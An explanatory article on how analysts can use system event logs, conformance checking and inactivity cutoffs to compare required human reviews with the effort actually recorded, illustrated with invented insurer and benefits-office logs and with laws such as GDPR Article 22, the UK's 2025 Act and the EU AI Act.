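# Using system logs to compare required human review with actual effort

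## What a required review is and what a log records

A required review is an examination that a person must carry out, under a law, policy or procedure, before a decision takes effect. For example, a judge reads a police officer's application before signing a search warrant. A doctor who works for an insurer looks at a patient's file before the insurer refuses to pay for treatment, and a second programmer reads a change to software before the company releases it. Many of these reviewers now work in computer systems that keep a time-stamped record, called an event log, of who opened what and when they decided. An investigator can use the log to compare the review that took place with the one that was required.

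### What a signature proves

Organisations require review mainly because a second person may catch an error made by the first person or a machine, and because a named person then answers for the decision. Rules on artificial intelligence rely on both reasons. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, under which people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to detect and address anomalies, and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, under which organisations should define and document human oversight. According to Naito, all such provisions presuppose that reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve, however much of it arrives.

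The usual evidence of a review is a signature or a click on "approve", which proves only that somebody signed or clicked. In September 2010 the US mortgage company GMAC Mortgage suspended evictions in 23 states because of the way its staff had completed forms that courts require. *Robo signing comes under scrutiny* (Moon, 2010) reported that employees had approved some foreclosure documents without reading them, and that one man had signed off 10,000 cases in a single month. A month of 21 eight-hour days contains 10,080 minutes, so he had about one minute per case even if he did nothing else. The company called the problem a technical defect and denied fraud. The practice soon became known as robo-signing, which the Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes as a few individuals signing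 large numbers of affidavits and other legal documents.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. No rule required the shoppers to read the agreement, but their behaviour shows that clicking "I agree" is weak evidence that someone has read the terms.

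Workload explains part of the problem. Naito writes V for the number of items that need review in a period, L for the reviewer time that one item takes at the required depth, and C for the reviewer time available. Substantive review is possible only if V × L ≤ C. If a reviewer receives 60 files a day and a proper reading takes ten minutes, the files need 600 minutes. An eight-hour day has 480, so the reviewer can leave twelve files unread or give each file eight minutes. Naito presents the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis, but he cites supporting evidence from patent offices. Examiners who have fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, and those patents are on average less valid. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of large language models, identifies fluent output as another cause, because a text that reads well can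 lead reviewers to sign off formally without questioning the evidence behind it.

A nominal review, commonly called rubber-stamping, is a required review that the reviewer records as done after little or no examination. It is one case of a wider gap that *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) describes between work-as-imagined, people's assumptions about how work should go, and work-as-done, what happens in practice. Hollnagel does not regard the gap as a fault in itself, because the people who write procedures usually do so away from the workplace and with partly outdated information.

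A fast approval may be sound. A reviewer who recognises a duplicate of a file she read that morning may need only five seconds to approve it, in which case the procedure's ten-minute requirement is wrong.

### What a log holds

An event log is a table to which a computer system adds a row each time something happens. *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions (Extended version)* (2019) gives the standard definition from process mining, the study of work processes through such records. Each event is an activity, possibly by a particular "resource" (a person or a machine), at a particular time and for a particular case. In plainer words, a row holds an action, a user, a time and an item. The extract below is invented and shows the log of an insurer whose rules require a doctor to review every proposed denial of payment.

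| Time | User | Action | Item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | system | places in reviewer 07's queue | claim 4417 |
| 09:02:10 | system | places in reviewer 07's queue | claim 4418 |
| 10:40:00 | reviewer 07 | opens claim | claim 4417 |
| 10:40:25 | reviewer 07 | opens treating doctor's letter | claim 4417 |
| 10:41:05 | reviewer 07 | turns to page 2 of letter | claim 4417 |
| 10:52:05 | reviewer 07 | returns to summary | claim 4417 |
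| 10:52:35 | reviewer 07 | approves denial | claim 4417 |
| 10:52:41 | reviewer 07 | opens claim | claim 4418 |
| 10:52:45 | reviewer 07 | approves denial | claim 4418 |

Both claims arrive in the queue at the same time. More than an hour and a half later, the reviewer opens claim 4417, then the letter from the patient's own doctor, then the letter's second page. The log has no new row for the next eleven minutes. The reviewer then goes back to the summary and approves the denial half a minute later. On claim 4418, the reviewer opens the claim and approves the denial four seconds later, without opening any letter.

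Conformance checking is a method from computer science for comparing a log with a prescribed process. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) gives the example of a process that starts with activity A, continues with B and C in either order, then D, and ends with E or F. A case that runs A, B, C, D, F fits. Conformance checking finds steps that people skipped or took out of order. It would not catch claim 4418 if the insurer's written process were "receive, open, decide", because the reviewer did those steps in order. To find a nominal review, the analyst also needs to know which documents the reviewer opened and how long the steps took.

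Few organisations set up their logs to measure review effort. The best-studied examples are the audit logs of electronic health records, which hospitals and clinics keep so that someone can later check who had access to a patient's data. The security rule under HIPAA, the US federal law on health information, requires organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic health information (eCFR, *Technical safeguards*, current in July 2026). *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), a newsletter from the US health department (HHS), lists the logs' uses as tracing improper access and disclosure, spotting intrusions and faults, and supplying forensic evidence after a breach. It does not list measuring how carefully a doctor reads. Researchers took that up later, as *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve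 cancer care* (Huilgol, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2022) describes.

This history affects what the logs contain. HHS notes that the security rule does not specify what a log should contain, so the detail varies from system to system. Some logs record almost every mouse movement. *EHR audit logs* (Adler-Milstein, Adelman and colleagues, 2020) reports that systems more commonly save storage by logging events on particular screens or documents and leaving out the underlying clicks. A security officer checking whether an employee looked at a neighbour's file needs little more than a record that the employee opened it, but an analyst of effort also needs to know when the employee closed it.

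Fields can be missing too. The audit log in *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation* had the four columns of the invented extract but did not reliably record which operation a click belonged to. The researchers therefore matched clicks to operations by patient, and had to leave out patients who had more than one operation within a month.

### Approval latency, dwell time and active time

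The invented extract contains enough to define the three durations that analysts take from logs. Approval latency is the time from when the reviewer receives an item to when they decide on it, including any wait in the queue. Dwell time runs from when the reviewer opens the item to when they close it or decide on it. Active time is the part of dwell time when the log records the reviewer at work, excluding long gaps, which in this example are those of more than a minute.

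| | Claim 4417 | Claim 4418 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval latency | 1 h 50 min 25 s | 1 h 50 min 35 s |
| Dwell time | 12 min 35 s | 4 s |
| Active time | 1 min 35 s | 4 s |

Approval latency measures how long the insurer took to decide, which is what the patient wants to know. It shows almost nothing about how well the reviewer read the claim. The two claims have nearly the same latency, and the one that the reviewer barely saw has the longer latency. Latency is useful when it is very short. If a reviewer approves an item twenty seconds after it arrives, the review took at most twenty seconds, even if the log lacks other details.

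Dwell time measures how long the item was open in front of the reviewer, and active time measures how much of that period left evidence of work. For claim 4417, they differ only by the eleven-minute gap, which the log cannot explain. The reviewer may have read page 2 of the letter closely, telephoned the treating doctor, or gone to lunch. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, describe the same ambiguity with a clinician who either read a note for three minutes or stepped away from the computer. The analyst decides whether to count such a gap by convention, using an inactivity cutoff, the longest gap that still counts as work.

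If a reviewer opens an item once and then decides, active time cannot exceed dwell time, and dwell time cannot exceed approval latency. The time the reviewer spent on the item at the screen usually lies between active time and dwell time. For claim 4417, that range is wide enough to matter, from one and a half to twelve and a half minutes, while for claim 4418 there is no range.

### Asking, watching and logging

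Before logs, anyone who wanted to know how people review had to ask them or watch them.

Asking reviewers about their work takes little effort and can reveal things that no log records, such as their reasons. But people are poor at estimating how much time they spend on things. In *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout*, doctors' and trainees' estimates of their after-hours time in the record system exceeded the logged time by more than five hours on average, though some of them may have counted email and other computer work. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of people's estimates of their screen time came within 5% of the figure on the device. Self-rated confidence is also unreliable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers who had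 missed a planted defect in an AI agent's code still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. When a review is required, reviewers may also be reluctant to admit that they didn't read the material, because they would be admitting to breaking a rule.

An observer can see what happens away from the screen. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026) had one trained observer follow 20 emergency doctors for one shift each, a total of 150 hours. The median doctor spent 15.9% of the shift talking with staff and 9.5% on the phone, and a log of the record system would show neither. But the observer waited outside patients' rooms for privacy and counted all the time doctors spent inside as patient care. The observer also could not follow the doctors home, so the researchers used the event log for the hours after the shift.

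Observation also changes what people do. Deeds, Hagan and colleagues (2025) watched clinicians through a shared screen for *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, and they list this effect among the study's limits. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, an electronic system in a Brazilian intensive care unit recorded that staff cleaned their hands on 70.6% of occasions while human observers were present, and on 40.3% of 26,421 occasions when they were not. The unwatched figure covers all hours of the day, so the observers' absence may not account for the entire drop, but a review is probably not typical when someone is watching it.

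Logs avoid the expense of observing reviewers and most of the distortion that observation causes, at least as long as reviewers do not know that anyone is timing them. They cover every item, including decisions made before anyone thought of checking. They also cover more people than any observer could. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* draws on the logged activity of 200,081 doctors at 396 organisations.

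Logs record actions on a screen, but not thought, conversation or reading on paper. Of the 102 log studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed, 17 warned that current measures may undercount work, for example when people read without clicking or typing. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the programmers who found and fixed the hidden defects spent a larger share of the task not typing than those who missed them, so counting keystrokes would have been a poor way to measure care. Huilgol and colleagues point out that recorded time is too long when a session stays open while the doctor is with a patient, and can be too short when several windows are open at once.

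Researchers can measure such errors by checking a log against another method. Adler-Milstein and colleagues describe a comparison in which the average logged visit lasted 15 minutes. Logged visit lengths were on average two minutes shorter than an observer's timings and three minutes shorter than audio recordings. Only eight of the 102 studies reviewed by Rule and colleagues reported any validation of their measures.

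A log is therefore better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. During the twelve minutes on claim 4417, the reviewer may have been reading carefully or away from the desk. If the treating doctor's letter exists only inside the insurer's system, and the reviewer never opened it, then the reviewer did not read it before approving the denial of claim 4418. To draw that conclusion, an analyst first has to find out whether reviewers also receive the file on paper or by email, or hear about the case in a meeting.

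### The order of the work

The analyst first turns the text of the rule into tests that can be checked against a log, such as whether the reviewer opened the medical file before deciding. The analyst then reconstructs the reading time from the raw events and decides how to handle gaps. Before counting the reviews that fall short, whether of warrants, insurance denials, medical notes or software changes, the analyst needs a benchmark for how long a review of such an item plausibly takes. Since a quick review can still be a good one, the analyst then tests whether quick reviewers miss more errors. The analyst also looks for signs that reviewers or their managers have adapted to the measurement. Privacy law, employment law and the rules of evidence limit how the results may be used.

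## Turning a written rule into tests on the log

Rules about review require acts such as reading and considering, which a computer cannot record. The analyst therefore looks in the log for actions the reviewer would have had to take to follow the rule. For example, a caseworker who read a letter on screen must have opened it.

Take an invented benefits office with the following rule. Before a refusal takes effect, a caseworker who did not draft it must read the claimant's file and medical letter, and then confirm or change the refusal. The file has 1,200 words and fills four pages on the screen. The letter, from the claimant's doctor, has 250 words on a single page. The analyst can check five claims against the log:

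- Presence: the person who confirmed the refusal is a caseworker and opened the claimant's file.
- Coverage: that person opened all four pages of the file, and the letter.
- Order: that person opened them before confirming.
- Independence: that person did not draft the refusal.
- Batching: that person confirmed the refusal on its own, not in one action with others.

The analyst adds a test for batching, which the rule does not mention, because a single click can confirm dozens of refusals that nobody has read.

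### Three cases

The table below shows what the office's log recorded for three refusals from the same day. Its rows follow the order the rule prescribes, so for case 302 the opening of the letter appears above the confirmation, although the letter was opened later.

| | Case 301 | Case 302 | Case 303 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the refusal | caseworker 03 | caseworker 03 | caseworker 21 |
| Opens file at page 1 | 09:14:00 | 10:02:00 | 11:05:00 |
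| Turns to page 2 | 09:15:20 | 10:02:40 | 11:06:10 |
| Turns to page 3 | 09:16:35 | 10:03:15 | 11:07:25 |
| Turns to page 4 | 09:17:50 | 10:03:50 | 11:08:30 |
| Opens medical letter | 09:19:05 | 10:05:10 | no row |
| Confirms refusal | 09:20:10 | 10:04:20 | 16:31:08, with 23 others |
| Confirming caseworker | caseworker 12 | caseworker 15 | caseworker 21 |

The tests give these results:

| Test | Case 301 | Case 302 | Case 303 |
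|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | pass | pass | pass |
| Coverage | pass | pass | fail |
| Order | pass | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail |
| Batching | pass | pass | fail |

In case 302, caseworker 15 opened every document, but she opened the letter 50 seconds after confirming the refusal. She may have needed the doctor's name for the notice to the claimant. An analyst who only counted the documents she opened would find the review complete, although the letter could not have influenced her decision.

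In case 303, caseworker 21 went through the file in the morning to draft the refusal. In the afternoon he confirmed his own draft together with 23 others. An analyst who doesn't check who wrote the refusal could mistake the morning's page turns for a careful review.

### Where the tests go wrong

Each test relies on something outside the log's rows. The presence test assumes that each account belongs to one person, which is false if caseworkers share a login. It also needs a staff list that shows who was a caseworker on the day of the decision.

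To test coverage, the analyst needs to know what the file contained when the caseworker decided. A caseworker who opens everything at ten and confirms at two has missed a second letter that the claimant sent at noon. The analyst could also wrongly count a letter as unread, because some systems display its text on the summary screen, where a caseworker can read it without creating a log row.

The order test depends on the systems' clocks agreeing. If the office keeps letters in a separate system whose clock runs a minute fast, caseworker 15 actually opened the letter at 10:04:10, ten seconds before she confirmed the refusal. She would then pass the order test, although she had only those ten seconds to read the letter.

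A refusal passes the independence test if the log shows two different accounts, but this does not show that the second person made her own judgment. A failed batching test does not prove that the reviews were nominal, because a caseworker might read 24 files over an afternoon and confirm them all at the end. The analyst should therefore check coverage and order for every refusal in the batch before calling any of them nominal.

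Sometimes a test's result should be "cannot tell". If the log records that a caseworker opened the file but not which pages she reached, the analyst cannot say whether she saw page 4. Counting such cases as passes would overstate the office's compliance, and counting them as failures would accuse people without evidence.

The rule implies presence, coverage, order and independence, so a well-established failure on any one of these four shows a breach. Passing all five tests does not show that caseworker 12 read case 301. Whether six minutes is long enough to read it is a separate question.

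### Conformance checking and its score

An analyst can write tests on the log by hand when a rule prescribes three steps, but conformance checking is easier when there are thirty steps and several permitted routes. Conformance checking works on traces. A trace is the sequence of events that the log holds for one case.

The usual technique, and the one in *Conformance Checking for Less* (2025), is alignment. Suppose the model, or prescribed process, for the benefits office has three steps: open the file, open the letter, confirm the refusal. The algorithm lines up each trace with the model. A step that appears in both costs nothing. A prescribed step with no matching event costs 1, and so does an event that the model does not allow at that point. There are usually several ways to line up the two sequences, and the algorithm chooses the cheapest. For case 303, treating the four page views as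 one step, the result is:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | open file | open letter | confirm refusal |
| Trace | open file | nothing | confirm refusal |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The cost becomes a score called fitness:

fitness = 1 − (alignment cost ÷ worst-case cost)

PM4Py, a Python library for process mining, uses this formula, which gives a trace with no deviations a fitness of 1. In the worst case, every prescribed step is missing and every logged event is surplus. For case 303, that would be three missing steps and two surplus events, or five deviations. The case has one deviation, so its fitness is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

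That is a high score for a review that left out the only medical evidence. The model also doesn't account for authorship or batches, so the score doesn't reflect that caseworker 21 approved his own draft along with 23 others.

Case 302 scores lower. The letter-opening step is missing where the model places it and counts as an extra step where the log records it, so the penalty is 2 out of a possible 6 and the fitness is 0.67. The caseworker who opened the letter late therefore ranks below the one who never opened it.

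The score also rises as the process gets longer. If the model included five more clerical steps, such as assigning the case and posting the notice, and caseworker 21's trace contained all of them, skipping the letter would count as 1 deviation out of a possible 15, and the fitness would be 0.93. Averaging across cases makes the skipped step even harder to detect. If ten refusals in a hundred skip the letter and the rest follow the model exactly, the office's mean fitness under the three-step model is 0.98.

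Analysts set the penalty for each deviation by their own judgement, so they can raise it for important steps. If missing the letter carries a penalty of 10 instead of 1, the fitness of case 303 drops to 1 − 10/14, or 0.29, but the fitness of case 302 rises to 0.87. The algorithm now gets the lowest total penalty for case 302 by accepting the late opening of the letter as the prescribed one and treating the confirmation as the step out of place, which gives a penalty of 2 out of a possible 15.

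Weighting therefore helps only if the analyst also gives a premature confirmation a high penalty, and then checks the result on traces whose faults are already known. It is safer to use alignment to find where each case departed from the rule, and to report each essential review step as a pass or a fail. The office's manager will find it more useful to know that ten refusals in a hundred went out before anyone opened the letter than to see an overall score of 0.98.

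A departure may also mean the model is wrong. *Conformance checking using cost-based fitness analysis* notes that real processes often deviate from hand-made models. For example, some claimants have no medical letter, and checking cases against a model without a route for them would flag a fault in every such case.

### Signed rounds and door records

Nuclear power stations ran the presence test more than thirty years ago, using door records instead of document records. Operators walk set rounds of the plant and note in a log that they have inspected each area. On 1 March 1992 a shift superintendent at the Seabrook station in New Hampshire compared one operator's entries with the security department's computerised card-key records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported in *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992) that the operator had logged "SAT" (satisfactory) for areas that the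 door records indicated he had not entered.

The company appointed a review team, which checked records back to the start of the plant's full-power licence and found more discrepancies. Some involved licensed operators and some were violations of the plant's technical specifications. Random checks at Haddam Neck had found no discrepancies at the time of the notice, but those at Millstone found that several equipment operators had not completed rounds they had logged. At Oyster Creek, staff who were already randomly comparing door entries with rounds also found falsified records. Across Seabrook, Millstone and Oyster Creek, at least one person lost his job, several resigned, and employers suspended several others.

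The NRC then sent inspectors to see how widespread the problem was. They found at least one mismatch between door records and written logs at 30 or more sites, according to the NRC's press release of October 1993. That figure counts sites, so a plant with one mismatch in ten thousand entries counts the same as a plant with hundreds of mismatches.

The companies' own checks found other problems, several of which had little to do with dishonesty. Some operators did not clearly understand what their signature on a log sheet meant. Others did a rigorous first tour of the shift and a much less formal second one. At one plant, managers found that operators could not reasonably complete the rounds in the time provided, which is Naito's condition V × L > C applied to checking doors instead of reviewing files. The NRC did not fine the companies, because they had found the violations themselves, corrected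 weaknesses and disciplined the staff involved.

Like event logs, door records are one-sided, and they also miss an operator who follows a colleague through without using his card. The 1992 notice also describes two technicians at the Vogtle plant in Georgia who did not follow the procedure for testing part of the reactor trip system and made up the calibration data. A door record could have shown that they were at the equipment, but not that the readings were false.

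### Laws that ask for "meaningful" review

The benefits office's rule lists the documents to read, but many laws require meaningful human involvement without specifying documents, a minimum time, or the traces a review should leave.

#### The GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a social benefit. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the meaning of "solely" to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than "a token review", so a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score without examining it.

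The order test differs between the two situations in which human review matters under Article 22. An organisation that wants to keep its decisions outside the article needs a person to take part before each decision takes effect. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent may decide automatically, but it must let the person affected obtain human intervention. That review can come after the decision, so the reviewer's page openings should fall between the complaint and the answer.

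A log is most useful here when it records no human action. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the case, Uber's systems had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, which cost the drivers income. Uber has appealed. The log of a process like that would have no row from a human user between the fraud alert and the deactivation. If an employee had clicked something at that point, the analyst would still have to find out what the employee had looked at.

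Even a real decision by a person may not be enough. Rijo describes the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, under which a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The lender's log can show how often staff departed from the score. If they almost never did, they may have followed it, or read each application and reached the same conclusion. The rate of departures alone cannot distinguish the two, but the coverage test can help, because staff who never opened the application had only the score to base their decision on.

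#### The UK's 2025 law

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026, replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers may settle particular cases by regulation.

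The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives more detailed criteria in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions with no human involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human took part. Most of the criteria correspond to something in a log, as the table shows.

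| ICO criterion | What a log can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Review comes before the decision applies | The order of opening, deciding and sending | Whether the reviewer had already made up her mind |
| Reviewer can change the outcome | Cases in which reviewers did change it | Whether a reviewer who never changes anything feels free to |
| Reviewer has suitable training | Which account decided, to match with training records | Whether the training was any good |
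| Reviewer takes the relevant data into account | Documents that nobody opened | Whether the reviewer weighed what she opened |

Most employers in the ICO's study of automated recruitment, *Meaningful human involvement*, thought their managers were making the decisions and software was only supporting them, but the evidence the regulator saw indicated otherwise. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager looks at the green ones first and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, which the ICO calls rubber-stamping. An employer could run a coverage test for this pattern by calculating, for each colour, how often managers opened the candidate's answers before deciding. An average over all candidates could hide the pattern, because the green candidates would raise the figure.

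UK law is now more permissive than Article 22 in that it lets organisations take most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. The Act keeps stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records, permitting automated decisions that use them only with explicit consent or on certain grounds of substantial public interest. If software rather than caseworker 03 had drafted the refusal in case 302, and drawn on the medical letter, the log would be good evidence that no human had considered the letter in time. The benefits office might then have taken an automated decision subject to the stricter rules.

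In *AdTech 3.0*, a report of 13 November 2026, the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, so an organisation that builds its tests on the draft guidance may have to revise them.

#### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs and oversight in high-risk systems, and none of them applies yet. The EU postponed the rules for these systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act*, last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

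Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be technically able to record events automatically. Most of Article 14 concerns what the people overseeing them must be able to do, which a log can hardly test, but one duty is precise. When a system identifies a person remotely, for example by their face, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify the result before anyone acts on it, as Blue Note Logic's list of deployers' obligations sets out. There are exceptions in policing and migration. Article 12 requires these systems' logs to identify the people who verified the result, so an analyst can check whether two different accounts recorded a verification before the action. The log could prove that the second check never took place, but not that the second person looked at the images rather than copying the first person's answer.

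Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to competent people and give them the necessary support. The IAPP's article on evidence gaps warns that teams tend to offer an organisational chart as proof, when the evidence should include a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

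Article 26, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also requires deployers to keep the logs that the AI system generates automatically, so far as they control them, for at least six months. Those logs might show that the software recommended a refusal at 10:01, while the record of when a caseworker opened the medical letter is in the office's document system. A deployer could therefore keep every log that Article 26 covers and still have no record of the review. Six months is also short, since the authority fined Uber in 2026 for incidents that took place between 2018 and 2022.

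## Rebuilding reading time from raw events

A caseworker can open every document in the right order without reading any of them. To find out how long each document was on her screen, the analyst turns the log's rows into durations by extracting the rows, aligning the clocks, removing events the software generated on its own, matching the rest to documents, grouping them into sessions, and deciding which gaps count as work.

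Case 304 is another refusal from the invented benefits office. The office now uses a document viewer that logs scrolling instead of page turns.

| Time | Event | Seconds to next event |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10:00 | system assigns case 304 to caseworker 12 | 3,000 |
| 10:00:00 | caseworker 12 opens file | 4 |
| 10:00:04 | scrolls | 36 |
| 10:00:40 | scrolls | 90 |
| 10:02:10 | opens medical letter | 3 |
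| 10:02:13 | returns to file | 300 |
| 10:07:13 | confirms refusal | none |

Approval latency is 3,433 seconds, or about 57 minutes. Dwell time is 433 seconds, a little over seven minutes. Active time can range from 7 seconds to the full dwell time, depending on the analyst's choices.

### From raw rows to a usable trace

The analyst starts with every row that the reviewer's account produced that day, including rows for other cases. Suppose caseworker 12 had opened another claimant's file at 10:02:20 and come back to case 304 at 10:07:10. Only ten seconds of the last five minutes would belong to case 304, and an extract limited to that case would not show this. Full extracts are large. According to Rule and colleagues, a year of raw logs from one health institution can run to hundreds of gigabytes. If a row lacks a case number, the analyst can sometimes place it by time. *Anesthesia Clinical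 Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation* sorted clicks into the periods before, during and after an operation by comparing their time stamps with the start and end of anaesthesia.

If the rows come from more than one system, the analyst then aligns the clocks, because an offset distorts both the order of events and their durations. If the clock on a separate letter store ran 30 seconds fast, the letter in case 304 would have been on the screen for 33 seconds, not the 3 calculated from the log, although the total of 433 seconds would not change. To measure the offset, the analyst looks for an action that both systems record, such as a click in the case system that opens a letter in the store. The offset is the usual difference between the paired time stamps, minus the loading time. Clocks drift, so one measurement may not hold for a whole year of data.

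Event logs also mix what people did with what the software did on its own, such as a server's response to a request for data. Automated rows can make an absent reviewer look busy. If the office's system saved the open screen every 30 seconds and wrote a row each time, case 304 would have no gap longer than 30 seconds. Under a 45-second cutoff, all 433 seconds would count as active, even if the caseworker had left the room. Rows at perfectly regular intervals are probably automated, and so are rows that continue through the night. The analyst can also carry out a scripted review on a test account and see which rows appear without a click.

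Removing too many events, by contrast, understates reading time. If the analyst discards the two scrolls in case 304 as trivial, the gaps become 130, 3 and 300 seconds, and active time under the 45-second cutoff falls from 43 seconds to 3. Many audit logs never record scrolling, so reading times rebuilt from them have the same problem.

*Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar) found that only 32 of 85 studies discussed how they had prepared the raw logs. Some preparation steps that suit a study of workload would ruin a study of review. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2019) excluded the 435 of 3,756 days on which a trainee doctor had used the record system for less than an hour, because trainees sometimes logged in remotely on days off. An analyst looking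 for rubber-stamping could not do the same, because the shortest records matter most.

The next step is to match each event to a document. Analysts usually credit the time between two events to whatever the reviewer opened or touched at the first one. In case 304, that gives the file 130 seconds and then another 300, and the letter 3 seconds. Matching is harder when the log uses technical codes. In *Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Beasley and colleagues, 2017), two family doctors and a data analyst sorted the 186 kinds of event that doctors had generated into 15 kinds of task. When the researchers compared the result with what an observer had seen, 11 kinds of event turned out to be misplaced, all of them billing tasks that had been counted as entering orders.

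The analyst must also decide which activity counts as part of a review. Arndt and colleagues counted only time on the telephone screen as telephone call time, leaving out the time doctors spent consulting notes and medication lists during the call. While reviewing case 304, caseworker 12 might look up the claimant's previous application, which has its own case number. The analyst should decide whether that lookup counts towards case 304 before calculating any times, since the choice could determine whether a review looks adequate.

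Finally, the analyst groups the events into sessions. A session is a stretch of one person's work on one item, and it ends when the person closes the item, logs out, or does nothing for longer than a set limit. If caseworker 12 had also looked at case 304 from 09:20 to 09:25, the case would have two sessions, and the analyst would add their lengths. Measuring from the first opening to the confirmation would give more than 47 minutes, most of it spent on other work. The inactivity limit depends on the question being studied. Rule, Chiang and Hribar found limits ranging from five minutes, to mark the end of an activity, to six hours, to mark the end of a shift.

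### Two formulas for active time

Within a session, call the times of the events t₀, t₁ and so on up to tₙ. Each gap is the difference between neighbouring times, gᵢ = tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁. The analyst chooses an inactivity cutoff c and calculates:

active time = the sum of all gaps gᵢ that are no longer than c

*Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* (2025) uses this formula with a cutoff of five minutes and describes it as a common way of estimating clinicians' workload. It treats a long gap as if no work took place in it. A variant gives the reviewer credit for the first part of a long gap:

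capped active time = the sum of min(gᵢ, c) over all gaps

min(gᵢ, c) is the smaller of gᵢ and c, so a gap longer than the cutoff counts as c seconds. *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) used this version with a cutoff of one minute.

The five gaps in case 304 after the caseworker opens the file are 4, 36, 90, 3 and 300 seconds. The formulas give these totals in seconds:

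| Cutoff | Long gaps dropped | Long gaps capped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7 | 22 |
| 45 seconds | 43 | 133 |
| 1 minute | 43 | 163 |
| 90 seconds | 133 | 223 |
| 5 minutes | 433 | 433 |

With a 5-second cutoff, only the 4-second and 3-second gaps count, for a total of 7 seconds. Capping the three longer gaps at 5 seconds each, instead of dropping them, raises the total to 22 seconds. With a 45-second cutoff, the 36-second gap also counts, and capping adds 45 seconds for each of the two remaining gaps.

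Dropping long gaps can make the result change a lot when the cutoff changes slightly. Raising the cutoff from 89 seconds to 90 increases active time from 43 seconds to 133, because the 90-second gap now counts in full. With capping, the same change raises the total only from 221 seconds to 223. Capping is therefore less sensitive to the exact cutoff, but it counts some of every long gap as active time, even when the reviewer left the desk at once.

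Even the wording of the cutoff can matter. Wang and colleagues describe theirs once as "five minutes or less" and once as "less than five minutes". The last gap in case 304 is exactly 300 seconds, so the case's reading time is 433 seconds under the first wording and 133 under the second. Exact ties are rare in logs that record seconds but common in logs that record only minutes.

### The cutoffs in use and silent reading

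Someone reading a page may not touch the mouse or keyboard for minutes, so a short inactivity cutoff misses some of their reading time. A long cutoff counts time when the person was away as reading.

Epic, a large American supplier of health record systems, uses a five-second cutoff. *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* (2025) describes a clock that stops after five seconds without mouse movement, keystrokes or clicks. Such a clock would count all of a doctor's reading time if she kept moving the pointer, but only five seconds if she read the page without touching the mouse or keyboard. Rule and colleagues describe Epic's active time as periods with gaps of less than five seconds between clicks or keystrokes, and do not mention mouse movement. The two accounts also seem to treat long gaps differently. The first resembles the capped formula, which would give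 22 seconds for case 304, while the second implies dropping the gap, which would give 7. An ordinary audit log does not record mouse movement, so an analyst who applies a five-second cutoff to one will not reproduce Epic's figures.

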